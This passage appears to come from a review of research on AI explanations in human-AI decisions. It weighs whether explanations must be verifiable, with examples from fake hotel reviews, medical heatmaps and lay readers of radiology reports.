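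Guo and colleagues reject the argument that explanations must be verifiable. An explanation can also help indirectly, by drawing a person's attention to a detail of the case that they then use in their decision. Even a general statement about the AI's accuracy, which doesn't let people check any particular answer, can help them judge when to rely on their own knowledge.

Guo and colleagues and Fok and Weld disagree less than it seems, because they judge success by different standards. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, people became more accurate, which Guo and colleagues count as a benefit. Fok and Weld count the same experiment as a failure because the person and the AI together did not outperform the AI alone. Their standard is the relevant one for a company that could let the AI decide alone. Where the law or good practice requires a person to decide, any improvement in that person's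 accuracy is worth having.

The results on feedback suggest another way explanations could help people who cannot verify an AI's answer. A doctor who cannot check a diagnosis at the time may still learn over many cases which heatmaps tend to accompany errors. This would help the doctor judge the AI's reliability without proving that any one diagnosis is right, and it would work only if heatmaps differ between right and wrong diagnoses.

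Some evidence also suggests that explanations can help people do more than judge whether the AI is right. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. In some cases, a person who had first answered incorrectly switched to the correct answer after seeing an explanation of the AI's answer, even though that answer was also wrong. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider the report, not just decide whether to accept the AI's advice.
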